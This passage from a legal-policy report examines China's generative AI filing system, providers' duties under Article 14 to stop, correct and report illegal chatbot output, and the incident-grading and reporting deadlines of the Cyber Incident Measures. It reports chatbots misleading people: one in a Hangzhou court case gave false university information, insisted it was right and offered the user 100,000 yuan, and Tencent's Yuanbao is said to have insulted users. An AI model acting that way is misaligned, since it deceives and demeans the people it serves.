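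Under the trigger about illegal or harmful information, misconduct after launch can require a new assessment. If a chatbot produced a banned political answer and screenshots of it spread across social media, the company would have good reason to think it owed one. A single abusive reply in a private chat would probably not be enough, since the reply has not spread. The company carries out the assessment itself, and its duty is to the authorities, so it need not tell the user who received the answer.

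### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally. The table compares the CAC's latest figures with earlier ones from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
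|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. In September and October the CAC added 133 filed services, while local offices added 224 registered apps. Three of the new filings were for AI that runs on a phone, and one was for a human-like interactive service, the type the Companion Measures regulate.

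The totals are cumulative, and 1,112 plus 133 is exactly 1,245. So either the CAC cancelled no filings in those two months, or it does not subtract cancelled filings from the total. Either way, a reader can't use the totals to find out whether a chatbot has lost its filing.

The algorithm register is a separate, longer list. It held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, while only 748 services had completed the full filing by the end of that year. Some of the difference comes from companies that file several algorithms and from tools that are only for business customers. The number of "approved" Chinese chatbots therefore depends on which list is used.

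### What the registers show

The algorithm register is useful to outsiders. The consultancy Trivium China collected its records into one spreadsheet and used them in *Seeking the next DeepSeek* to study which companies and regions were building generative AI, and for which industries. According to Gradient Flow, the spreadsheet lists each tool's name, company, province, registration number and date, along with what the tool does and whether its customers are businesses or consumers.

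The descriptions contain little detail. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, looked at the first 30 public entries, most of which were a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, said that the algorithm added three kinds of popularity and multiplied the sum by an interaction rate, and Sheehan and Du pointed out that an outsider could have guessed this.

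Regulators also receive a good deal of information that does not appear in the public entry. Sheehan and Du studied the register's user manual and found that companies had to name each training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload the security self-assessment. They found no sign that companies had to hand over the algorithm or its code.

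The CAC's list of generative AI services records successful filings. It leaves out services that failed, were still waiting or had to retrain their models before they passed, so there is no way to calculate a pass rate. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had filed successfully, but Bit Wise cautions that many of the others may never have applied, since research institutions had built 60 of them.

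The Cyberspace Administration of China requires apps already online to display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page. A parent who finds a disturbing reply in the homework helper could use these details to identify the model's developer and complain to that company. But the parent could not tell from them whether the same model had upset other children.

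### Past incidents and incident plans

The documents that the Guangzhou guide lists for the three procedures don't include a record of past incidents. This is understandable for a new chatbot, which may have no incidents to record. The gap is more serious when a company files a new version of a chatbot that has already misbehaved, or brings to China a service that has caused harm abroad.

Article 33 of the 2022 provisions comes closest to requiring companies to disclose earlier problems. It allows the authorities to cancel a filing that a company obtained by "hiding relevant circumstances" or submitting false materials. If a developer's tests showed that its companion app encouraged self-harm, and the developer left those results out of its self-assessment, officials could argue that it had hidden relevant circumstances. But the article does not define that term, and the developer could respond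 that nobody had asked for the results.

Incident plans are a little better covered. Article 7 of the 2022 provisions requires every provider to have a system for responding to security incidents, as part of its "primary responsibility for algorithmic security". One of the four algorithm filing documents explains how the company meets that responsibility. Xie and Zhao describe this document as fairly substantial, covering the company's organisation, internal rules and safety measures. A complete account should therefore include the incident system. The guide's list for the generative AI filing has no separate incident plan, though the assessment report or the filing form may touch on the subject.

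A regulator may thus know before launch that a company has a procedure for incidents without necessarily knowing whether the company has ever needed it.

### Can a chatbot lose its filing?

Under Article 33, a provider can lose its filing for deception, for closing the service without cancelling the filing, or for having already received a severe penalty for grave illegality, such as an order to close its website or the loss of its business licence. Misconduct after launch is not in itself a ground for cancellation. When a filing is cancelled because of a severe penalty, the cancellation adds little to that penalty.

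Article 33 of the algorithm recommendation provisions was written for algorithm filing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures adopts the provisions' "formalities" for filing, changing and cancelling, but it is debatable whether these include the power to cancel a filing as a punishment. The provisions have no procedure for suspending a filing.

When a chatbot misbehaves, regulators can act on the service more directly, without affecting its filing number. Under Article 28 of the 2022 provisions, they can assess an algorithm, point out problems and set a deadline for fixing them. The Interim Measures also allow them to order a provider to suspend its service in serious cases.

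### Is filing really a licence?

On paper, filing is not a licence. Article 23 of the Interim Measures requires an administrative permit only where a law or administrative regulation does, and the 2022 provisions let companies file after launch and require officials to accept complete materials. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang took a similar view. Bit Wise quotes her as reporting lawyers' observations that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, without obtaining a licence. But Matt Sheehan, one of the two researchers who studied the algorithm register, concluded that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

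Sheehan's account of the full generative AI filing is more convincing. The official Guangzhou guide tells companies that fail the test to adjust their models and try again. An office that only collected paperwork would have no reason to ask for that. Zhang's description better fits the local registration of apps, and those apps now make up about 43% of the combined total. The two scholars may partly have been describing different procedures.

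Apple also registered its AI features, Apple Intelligence, before launching them in China. They appeared on the regulator's list for iPhones in July 2026, which cleared the way for a long-awaited launch, according to Sellers (2026) in *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*. In October, the state newspaper China Daily used the word "approved" in its headline, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) reported in November that Apple had registered again to bring the features to tablets and laptops. The filing may not have been the only cause of the delay, but even a company of Apple's size evidently did not think it could launch first and file later.

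App stores can make such requirements harder to avoid. Xie and Zhao recount that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. It told developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. It was referring to permits required under the deep synthesis rules and permits from the industry ministry, so this is not direct evidence about the newer filing. But it shows how a private company can stop an app without any public decision by the CAC.

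The growth in the number of listed models is the best evidence against calling the system restrictive. The list had 190 models in August 2024 and more than six times as many by October 2026. The CAC's director also promised in 2024 to streamline filing and cut its costs for companies. Most serious applicants probably get through, but filing is still a licence, and it matters for misconduct because it gives officials power over a particular company.

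Officials have considerable power before launch, and almost none of it is visible to the public. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answers can send the company back to retrain it without fining the company or publishing a decision. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because if it doesn't pass, it adjusts its model and applies again. Some companies could be stuck repeating this process for a long time, and the public would never learn what their chatbots had said in the tests.

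After launch, the CAC's power depends more on what the company wants next. Bit Wise reported that the CAC seemed to stay in contact with providers once their models were online, but gave no example of the CAC withdrawing a filing because of a chatbot's behaviour. The threat of withdrawal could still be effective. A developer that plans a new product will need the same officials to accept another filing. It may also have many business customers whose own registrations depend on its filed model, and withdrawing that filing would cause problems for all of them. Such a developer has good reason to fix a fault quickly after a private phone call from the regulator.

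## The duty to stop, correct and report illegal output

Article 14 of the Interim Measures sets out what providers must do when they discover illegal output from a chatbot that is already online. It is the closest the Measures come to a duty to report incidents. One of its two sentences covers illegal content, and the other covers users who break the law with the chatbot's help.

### What the provider must do

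A provider that discovers "illegal content" must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it. It must then fix the problem and report to the authorities. The fix must use "measures such as model optimization training", in the translation hosted by CYRILLA, an online database of digital rights law.

Stopping and removing illegal output suits a website better than a chatbot. Deleting a post from a social network removes that copy, but removing one chatbot answer achieves little because the chatbot can write the same answer for the next user in slightly different words. A company would probably add a filter first and then retrain the model. The words "such as" leave room for other fixes, and a company might argue that a new entry on its keyword list is enough. That would leave the model unchanged, and a user who rephrased the question might get the same answer.

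In the Chinese text, the word for "promptly" (及时) comes before the steps to stop and remove the content. It doesn't clearly apply to the retraining or the report.

Article 14 sets no minimum level of seriousness, so one illegal answer to one user triggers the same duties as an answer that thousands of people have read. If a large service let through 50 illegal answers a day and its staff found them all, the company would have to report all 50. The article leaves open whether it could report them in a weekly list.

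The official questions and answers on the Measures describe the duty to stop illegal output and correct the model, but leave out the duty to report that output. They mention reporting only in connection with users who break the law.

### When a user breaks the law

If a provider discovers that someone is using the chatbot for illegal activities, such as writing scam messages, it must act against that user "in accordance with the law or agreement". The agreement is the contract that Article 9 requires providers to sign with registered users. The provider can warn the user, restrict some functions, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report the case to the authorities.

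Article 14 expressly requires a company to keep records of its users' offences but not of its chatbot's illegal answers.

Both parts can apply to the same conversation. If a user tricks a chatbot into writing a separatist slogan, the provider has produced illegal content and may also decide that the user misused the service. This could discourage users from complaining about political answers, because complaining draws attention to the question they asked.

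### What changed from the April 2023 draft

The CAC's April 2023 draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, was stricter on correction but did not require providers to report illegal output. Article 15 would have required providers to filter any output that did not conform to the Measures, whether they found it themselves or a user reported it. They would also have had to prevent the model from generating it again within three months, through further training or similar methods.

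The draft also required generated content to be "true and accurate", so an invented book title would have broken the rules and started the three-month period. The draft's wording was much broader than the description in *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Luo, Dan and Ponder, 2023), which presents the deleted deadline as a rule about illegal content.

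Han Kun's article-by-article comparison of the two texts shows that the final version limited the duty to illegal content, dropped the three-month deadline and added the requirement to report to the authorities. The rule on misuse by users also became narrower. The draft would have made providers suspend or terminate the service for anyone who used it for spam, online hype or breaches of "social virtue". The final article covers only illegal activities and allows milder responses, but it requires a report.

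Most of these changes helped companies, since a missed three-month deadline would have been easy to prove. Duan, Cai and Jin saw the final Measures as more tolerant of a technology that was still immature. But the deadline also gave companies time, and without it a regulator can argue that a company should have corrected a serious fault within days. The final Measures also require companies to report illegal output to regulators, which the draft did not.

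### Illegal, undesirable or just inaccurate

The Interim Measures do not define "illegal content", and according to Luo and colleagues, no other Chinese regulation clearly defines it. The best guide is the 2019 content rules, which divide bad content into two classes. Article 6 lists 11 kinds of "illegal information", including subversion, terrorism, obscenity, insults, defamation, and rumours that disturb economic or social order. Article 7 lists nine kinds of "undesirable information" (不良信息), including sexual innuendo, gore, vulgarity, incitement to regional discrimination, and content that might lead children to copy unsafe behaviour. Producers must not create illegal information, but they only have to take measures to prevent undesirable information.

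Article 14 of the Interim Measures refers only to illegal content, so an answer that is merely undesirable should not trigger it. The national standard is little help in distinguishing the two, because it puts both in one category, which CSET translates as "illegal and unhealthy information".

Content that violates a person's rights is harder to classify. Article 4 forbids infringing people's reputation or privacy, but it uses the phrase "prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" only in its clause on political, criminal and harmful content. The draft separately required companies to stop output that violated someone's reputation, privacy or image rights. The final text dropped this requirement, either because the drafters thought "illegal content" already covered such cases or because they preferred to leave them to the civil courts. The first explanation seems more likely for clear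 violations. A chatbot's false claim that a named person committed theft breaks the Civil Code's rules on reputation, so it would be odd to call that output legal.

A ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court has made the line between illegal and inaccurate output clearer. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, describes the case. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan and lost.

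The court held that providers have a strict duty to review illegal content. They also have to warn users clearly that answers may be wrong and use technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy, such as having the model look up documents before it answers. Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao, commenting in the same newspaper, called the duty on illegal content a duty of result, meaning that a provider is at fault as soon as its chatbot generates such content, while on accuracy it only has to make reasonable efforts.

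CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, notes that the court based this distinction partly on Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The case was about compensation, so the court did not have to decide what a company must report. Still, if falsity alone doesn't make an answer unlawful, it is hard to see how it could make the answer "illegal content" under Article 14.

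### What counts as discovery

The duties in Article 14 begin when a provider "discovers" (发现) illegal content. An employee who reads a banned answer in a chat log has clearly discovered it, but other cases are less certain.

One unclear case is a user complaint that nobody has checked. The draft expressly covered content that users reported, while the final article mentions only discovery. A company could argue that it has discovered nothing until its staff confirm the complaint. That argument is reasonable for a day or two but not for a month, because Article 15 requires companies to handle complaints promptly.

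Another unclear case is when a model generates illegal content and a filter detects and blocks it before the user sees it. If this counts as discovery, a large service might have to send the authorities thousands of reports a day about answers nobody read. If it does not, the authorities may never learn that a model often produces banned content and that only its filter keeps users from seeing it.

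Because the duty applies only once a company discovers illegal output, companies also have a reason not to look very hard for it. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, which expressly cover question-and-answer dialogue, limit this problem. Article 10 of those provisions requires providers to review both what users enter and what the system produces, using software or staff. A company that did no monitoring would break that rule even if it never discovered anything to report under Article 14.

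### Where the report goes and who else learns of it

Article 14 does not name the office that receives the report, and any agency that supervises generative AI could be "relevant". CMS's *China Promulgated Framework Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a law firm's summary, calls the obligations in the Measures "quite brief" and advises reading them with other Chinese rules on data, algorithms and internet services. Two older sets of rules fill some of the gaps.

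| | Interim Measures, Article 14 | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Articles 10 and 11 | 2019 content rules, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Generative AI providers | Deep synthesis providers | Platforms |
| What triggers a report | Illegal content; illegal use | Illegal or undesirable information; false information made or spread with the service | Illegal or undesirable information |
| Records | For illegal use only | Yes | Yes |
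| Who receives the report | "Relevant" departments | Cyberspace departments and other relevant departments | "Relevant" departments |
| When to report | Not specified | Promptly, for illegal or undesirable information | Not specified |
| Form of the report | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Notice to affected users | None | None | None |

The Deep Synthesis Provisions are the most useful guide. A chatbot company that follows them will report promptly to the CAC or its local branch and keep a record. Later rules set deadlines in hours for some incidents, but Article 14 sets none.

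The Deep Synthesis Provisions also require companies to report undesirable information, but it is debatable whether this duty still applies to chatbots. The agencies behind the Interim Measures wrote that newer rule specifically for generative AI and limited its reporting duty to illegal content, a limit that would have little effect if the older duty still applied in full. However, the Interim Measures do not exempt chatbots from the older provisions, and Article 12 relies on them for labelling. A company can also obey both rules at once, so the newer one does not need to override the older. The argument that the older duty still applies is stronger, and a cautious company would report both illegal and undesirable content.

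The 2019 rules for platforms are less certain to apply, because Article 9 of the Interim Measures treats chatbot companies as producers. 中伦律师事务所 (2024), the law firm Zhong Lun, argued that ChatGPT is both a producer and a platform and that its content controls should reflect both roles. If so, a chatbot company would also have to prepare an annual report on how it manages content. The required topics include this work and how the public rates it, but not individual incidents. The rules don't expressly require the company to publish the report.

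None of these rules requires a company to tell users that they received an illegal answer. The closest is Article 11 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which requires a provider to promptly take steps to refute false information if it finds that someone has used its service to make or spread it. The refutation may reach the public, but it can correct a rumour without revealing which chatbot wrote it. The wording also fits a person who uses AI to fake a news story better than a chatbot that makes a mistake on its own.

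The legal scholar Xu Wei (2025) suggests a more direct remedy in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, an article on damages for harm caused by generative AI. When a chatbot has damaged someone's reputation, the company could send a correction to the users who saw the false answer, or publish corrections on a special page. This would be practical where the company still has its chat logs. But Xu proposes it as a remedy for the person whose reputation was damaged, so it would not cover someone who received a banned answer or bad advice.

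### Complaints to the company and to the authorities

Most chats are private, so a company may learn about a bad answer only if the user complains. Article 15 requires providers to offer a convenient way to complain, publish how they handle complaints and how long a reply will take, and tell people the outcome. Each company sets its own time limit for replying.

This complaint route is broader than Article 14 in two ways. It is open to the public as well as to users, so someone a chatbot has defamed in another person's conversation can complain. It also covers legal content, so someone who received a cruel but legal reply, or a made-up fact, is entitled to an answer from the company. However, the company does not have to pass these complaints to the authorities or publish how many it receives.

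Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that Chinese courts may also hold a platform partly responsible for copyright infringement if it profits from its service and lacks reasonable controls, including a way to complain. Liang advises companies to keep incident logs and records of how they handled complaints, in case someone sues. Companies that follow this advice will have far more information about their chatbots' failures than Article 14 requires them to report.

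Article 18 also gives users the right to complain to the authorities if a service breaks the law or the Interim Measures. The draft allowed complaints about generated content, but the final version covers the whole service, so users can also report a company that has no complaint channel or makes no serious effort to improve accuracy. The Measures do not require users to complain to the company first, and they set no deadline for the authorities to reply.

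Article 18 probably makes Article 14 more effective. A company that hides an illegal answer takes the risk that the user has already sent a screenshot to the CAC, which could then use its inspection powers to find out what the company knew. This pressure is weakest for harm that users do not notice, such as a false answer they believe.

### Three outputs under the rules

The table applies these rules to three kinds of answer.

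| Output | Report under Article 14? | Report under the Deep Synthesis Provisions? | Correction under the April 2023 draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned political answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, within three months |
| Unprovoked insult in a private chat | Probably not | Possibly | Probably |
| Invented legal citation | Normally no | Probably not | Yes, within three months |

Article 14 applies most clearly to banned political answers. Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph calling for part of China to secede, which both Article 4 of the Interim Measures and Article 6 of the 2019 rules forbid. Once the provider discovers the answer, Article 14 requires it to block the answer, correct the model and report to the authorities, even if only one person saw the answer and nobody was harmed.

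**An unprovoked insult**, like those Tencent's Yuanbao has directed at users, is a harder case. The clause of the 2019 rules that bans insults also refers to infringing reputation, which a private insult probably does not do. In *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), an article on AI and the right to reputation, Cheng Xiao explains that reputation in Chinese law is what other people think of someone, so an insult can harm it only if a third person learns of it. When a chatbot insults the user it is talking to, nobody else learns of the insult.

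Sustained abuse could still be illegal as a danger to mental health. But a regulator would have a better case against a single rude remark under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, since swearing might count as vulgar and therefore undesirable.

If a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and it invents a court judgment, the output is false but not normally illegal. Under the Hangzhou ruling, the company must make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy and warn users, but Article 14 does not require it to report the error. The April 2023 draft would have required the company to stop the model from repeating the invention.

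The result changes if the made-up judgment says that a real, named businessman took bribes. The lawyer is then a third party who has read a false accusation, so by Cheng's reasoning the chatbot has published it. The answer could be illegal, and the company would have good reason to report it. A false statement about someone else is therefore more likely to be reportable than an insult aimed at the user.

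Whether Article 14 applies depends on the type of content, regardless of how much damage it does. A company must report a banned slogan that one person reads and forgets, but normally doesn't have to report an invented precedent that makes someone lose a court case. People ask general chatbots about every subject, and the Hangzhou court treated errors leniently because, according to CTILS, it thought the company was technically unable to check every answer for accuracy. That is a good argument against making companies prevent every error, but a much weaker one against making them report the few errors that they know have seriously hurt someone.

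The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers did not settle what extra care a company owes when a false answer leads to mental harm or death. The reporting duty is just as unclear in such cases. If a chatbot invented a medicine dose and a user became ill after taking it, a regulator could call the answer an illegal danger to health. The company could reply that the answer was only inaccurate and that the company had taken reasonable measures to prevent mistakes.

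## How incidents are graded and how fast they must be reported

Article 14 sets no reporting deadline and no minimum level of seriousness. The Cyber Incident Measures, which the CAC issued on 11 September 2025, set both. They sort incidents into four grades and give most companies four hours to report the more serious ones. But they cover damage to networks and data, so they don't apply to many chatbot failures. The Emergency Response Guide, which TC260 adopted four days later, covers more of those failures but is not binding.

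### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

Article 12 of the Cyber Incident Measures defines an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and business applications in it, and also has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a security flaw, human error, faulty software or hardware, or a natural disaster. An engineer who accidentally leaves a database of chats open to the internet can therefore cause an incident even if no hacker is involved.

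The first part of the definition is the hardest to apply to chatbots. When a chatbot writes a banned slogan or makes up a medicine dose, its servers are running normally and no data has gone missing. A regulator could argue that a software defect in the model has harmed a "business application". That argument is strained for a single bad answer, but more plausible if the company has to take the whole chatbot offline.

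The reporting duty falls on "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide for companies, says this covers a wide range of businesses in every industry. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is clearly covered.

Article 5 requires network operators to have contracts that oblige their security, maintenance and other service suppliers to tell them promptly about incidents the suppliers detect and to help report them. A start-up that runs its chatbot on a rented model could use such a clause to make the model's developer tell it about a leak. The Interim Measures do not require similar contract terms for illegal output.

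According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the Measures add grades, deadlines and procedures to the existing duty to report under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but create no new substantive obligations. This fits their rank as a departmental rule.

### The four grades

The grades are general, relatively major, major and particularly major. An annex to the Measures describes each grade in words and then gives numerical thresholds. According to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025), meeting any one threshold is enough to put an incident in that grade. An incident that meets none of the criteria for the three higher grades is general. The table combines the firm's figures with those in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting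 Rules* by the lawyer Samuel Yang (2025).

| What is measured | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaked | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan | Over 20 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |
| People who lost essential services such as water or power | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |
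| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
| Illegal content on a home page | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Illegal content on other pages | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Reposts of illegal content on social platforms | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Views or clicks on illegal content | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Other thresholds apply when government or news websites go offline, or when someone steals "important data", a legal category for data that could affect national security or the public interest if leaked.

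A chatbot that spreads banned text can fall under the last four rows of the table only if somebody attacked and altered the site or platform involved. Yang's summary mentions only an "impact" on official information systems or major news websites that leads to the spread of harmful information. *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a briefing from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, adds online platforms to the list and states the attack condition explicitly. The CAC's 2023 draft of the grading annex had the same condition, worded as 被攻击篡改 ("attacked and tampered with").

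These thresholds are therefore meant for incidents such as a hacker replacing a news site's home page with a political slogan. If a chatbot produces the same slogan by itself, the number of people who read it does not count toward a grade.

The annex also covers other incidents that pose a "relatively serious" threat to national security, social order or the public interest, without setting a numerical threshold. A provincial CAC could try to use this wording to grade a banned answer that millions of people had seen, but it would still have to show that the answer met the definition of a cybersecurity incident.

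None of the numerical thresholds is based on deaths or injuries. A suicide encouraged by a chatbot would raise the incident's grade only if officials applied the same general wording.

### Whether the lowest grade needs a report

Lawyers disagree about whether companies must report general incidents. Latham & Watkins concluded that companies must report every incident that meets the definition, whatever its grade. Zhong Lun, JETRO and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) all stated that the duty begins with incidents graded relatively major. Yang leaned toward this second reading but suggested that cautious companies might report general incidents until the CAC gives more guidance.

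The text of the Measures supports the majority. Article 4, in China Law Library's full translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, requires operators to grade an incident and report it if it falls in one of the top three grades. Companies would have little reason to grade incidents if they had to report every one to the same office within the same four hours.

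The official reporting channels differ in the grades they list. Yang found that the CAC's reporting website offered only the top three, while the form that JETRO copied from the CAC's WeChat app also has boxes for "general" and "other". A company can apparently report a general incident if it wants to.

### Who reports to whom

| Who has the incident | Who receives the report | Deadline | If the incident is major or particularly major |
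|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The authority that protects infrastructure in its sector, and the police | 1 hour | The sector authority tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party or state body, or a unit directly under one | Its own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |
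| Any other network operator | Provincial CAC | 4 hours | The provincial CAC tells the national CAC within 1 hour |

Most chatbot companies are in the last row. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power grids and payment networks, and the authorities notify the companies that operate it, according to Latham & Watkins. The one-hour limit applies when an incident involves the infrastructure itself. If a bank's customer-service chatbot ran on a separate system and leaked data, the bank could argue that it had four hours to report, but this would be risky.

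According to the CAC's questions and answers on the Measures, the 30-minute deadline for the worst incidents binds the sector authority, not companies, and starts when the authority receives a company's report. Some accounts, including CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* and JETRO's table of deadlines, wrongly apply it to companies. JETRO's table also gives ordinary companies one hour for major incidents, but that deadline applies to the provincial CAC.

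The Measures do not specify when a company's own reporting period starts. Latham & Watkins thinks it probably starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, which was the CAC's position in earlier guidance. In China Law Library's translation, operators grade an incident "upon becoming aware" of it. On that reading, as with "discovers" in Article 14, a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time to report.

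Companies must also follow any special reporting rules for their industry and promptly tell the police about suspected crimes. Members of the public can use the CAC's reporting channels too, which include a hotline (12387), a website, email and WeChat. A user who finds other people's chats in his account could therefore report the leak before the company does.

### What the company has to report

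Under Article 7, a report should cover:

- the company and the affected system
- when and where the incident happened, its type and grade, the harm so far, and what the company has done about it
- how the incident may develop and what further harm it could cause
- a preliminary view of the cause
- leads for investigators, such as possible attackers and the flaws they used
- planned next steps and any help the company needs
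- how the company has preserved the evidence

For ransomware, the company must add the amount demanded and how and when the attacker wants it paid.

Few companies can answer all this in four hours, so the first report needs only the first two items. Even those require the company to choose a grade. If it knows that an intruder opened a database of three million chats but not how many the intruder copied, it has to estimate. The official form allows for this by requiring an "initial" grade and the reasons for it.

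The sources conflict on when the remaining details are due. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours, while Yang and Zhong Lun say the article requires only a timely supplement. The official form, reproduced by Yang and JETRO, gives 72 hours after the first report and is probably the best guide to what officials expect. Important new developments require a further report whenever they occur.

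The company must also send a final report through the same channel within 30 days of finishing its response. It covers the causes, the harm, who was responsible, what the company has fixed and what it has learned. For chatbot incidents, its account of the causes would make it the most useful document for outside researchers, but the Measures do not require the company or the CAC to publish it.

The Measures mostly exclude near misses, events that could have caused a reportable harm but did not, because their definition of an incident requires actual harm. Latham & Watkins points out that the Network Data Security Management Regulations cover some near misses. Since January 2025, those regulations have given companies 24 hours to report security flaws and similar risks that threaten national security or the public interest. Suppose a researcher warns a chatbot company that anyone could read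 other users' chats by changing a number in a web address. If nobody has done so yet, the company may have no incident to report within four hours, but it may have to report the flaw within 24.

### When prompt reporting reduces liability

Under Article 11, officials "may" reduce or waive a company's liability for an incident, depending on the circumstances, if the company took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. As written, the article requires all four, and meeting them does not guarantee relief.

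A company with poor security therefore cannot protect itself just by reporting quickly. The offer gives such companies the least incentive to report, though the regulator most needs to hear from them. A company that stored chats without a password knows that it has failed the first condition, and its report would give officials evidence against it.

Article 10, by contrast, provides for heavier punishment of both the company and the people responsible if late, incomplete, false or concealed reporting leads to serious harm. The Measures set no fines themselves and rely on other laws, including the amended Cybersecurity Law, which allows fines of up to 10 million yuan. Yang thought the CAC's general rules on penalties might leave more room to increase punishments for reporting failures than to reduce them.

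A well-run company has good reason to report an incident, because it can expect some credit for doing so. A careless company's decision depends more on how likely it thinks someone else is to reveal the incident. The public hotline makes exposure more likely for a leak that users can see, but it has little effect on one that only the company's engineers know about.

### Telling the people whose data leaked

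The Cyber Incident Measures require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but not to users or the public. Other laws partly cover user notification when personal information leaks. JETRO cites Article 29 of the Data Security Law, which requires companies to tell users promptly about data security incidents, and the more detailed Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law.

Under Article 57, a company that has leaked, altered or lost personal information must tell both the authorities and the people affected. The notice must describe the kinds of information involved, the cause and the possible harm. It must also explain what the company has done, what people can do to protect themselves and how to contact the company. The article also covers leaks that may have happened.

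Article 57 applies no matter how many people are affected. A company that leaks 500 users' chats must follow it, even though the leak is below the personal information threshold for reporting under the Cyber Incident Measures.

The article has one large exception. A company does not have to tell the people affected if its measures effectively prevent harm, although the authorities can order it to do so if they think harm is possible. This makes sense when the stolen files were encrypted and the thief cannot read them. It is harder to justify for readable chats, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company cannot undo the disclosure once someone has read them. The company itself first judges whether the exception applies, and a user who hears nothing has no way to know why.

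### The Emergency Response Guide

TC260 opened the draft Guide for comment on 18 December 2024 and closed the consultation by the end of the month, according to Digital Policy Alert. It released the final version on 22 September 2025. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) emphasises content in its headline but notes that the Guide also covers misinformation and cyberattacks.

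The Guide's ten categories of incident come from GB/T 20986-2023, the same recommended standard that the CAC used for the grades in the Cyber Incident Measures. The CAC's reporting form has nine types:

- malicious programs
- cyberattacks
- data security
- equipment failure
- operations that break the rules
- hidden security risks
- abnormal behaviour
- natural disasters and other events beyond anyone's control
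- other incidents

The form has no box for content breaches. MLex lists them among the Guide's categories, and adding them to the nine makes ten, which is probably the Guide's full list. If so, the official form leaves out the one category that matters most for chatbot misconduct. A company reporting a banned answer on the form would have to tick "other". This is further evidence that the CAC did not design its four-hour system for what chatbots write.

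The Guide also has four severity levels. MLex reports that the levels depend on factors including how important the AI service and its data are and how serious the business losses are. A company could therefore give an incident a high severity level under the Guide yet not have to report it under the Measures.

The rest of the Guide follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law, which the country uses for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper on emergency preparedness describes the Guide, summarise what it expects in each phase:

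| Phase | What the company should do | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparation before anything goes wrong | Decide who can switch the chatbot off at night |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch the service continuously | Notice a sudden rise in blocked answers |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly once there is an emergency | Turn off the feature that is failing |
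| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess its own response | Find out why the filter missed the answers |

The examples are illustrations and do not come from the Guide.

For the second phase, the Guide recommends automated, real-time monitoring of what users type and what the model answers. A company that follows this advice will find illegal answers that no user has complained about, and then have to report them under Article 14. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because software has to read their private conversations and any stored record of flagged chats could leak.

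Some of what the Guide recommends is already compulsory. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to have an emergency plan, activate it when an incident occurs and report the incident under the relevant rules. JETRO advises companies to practise their plans at least once a year and keep records for inspectors. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers to review inputs and outputs. But a user who was insulted or misled could not force a provider to give users any notice that the Guide recommends.

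### Three incidents and their deadlines

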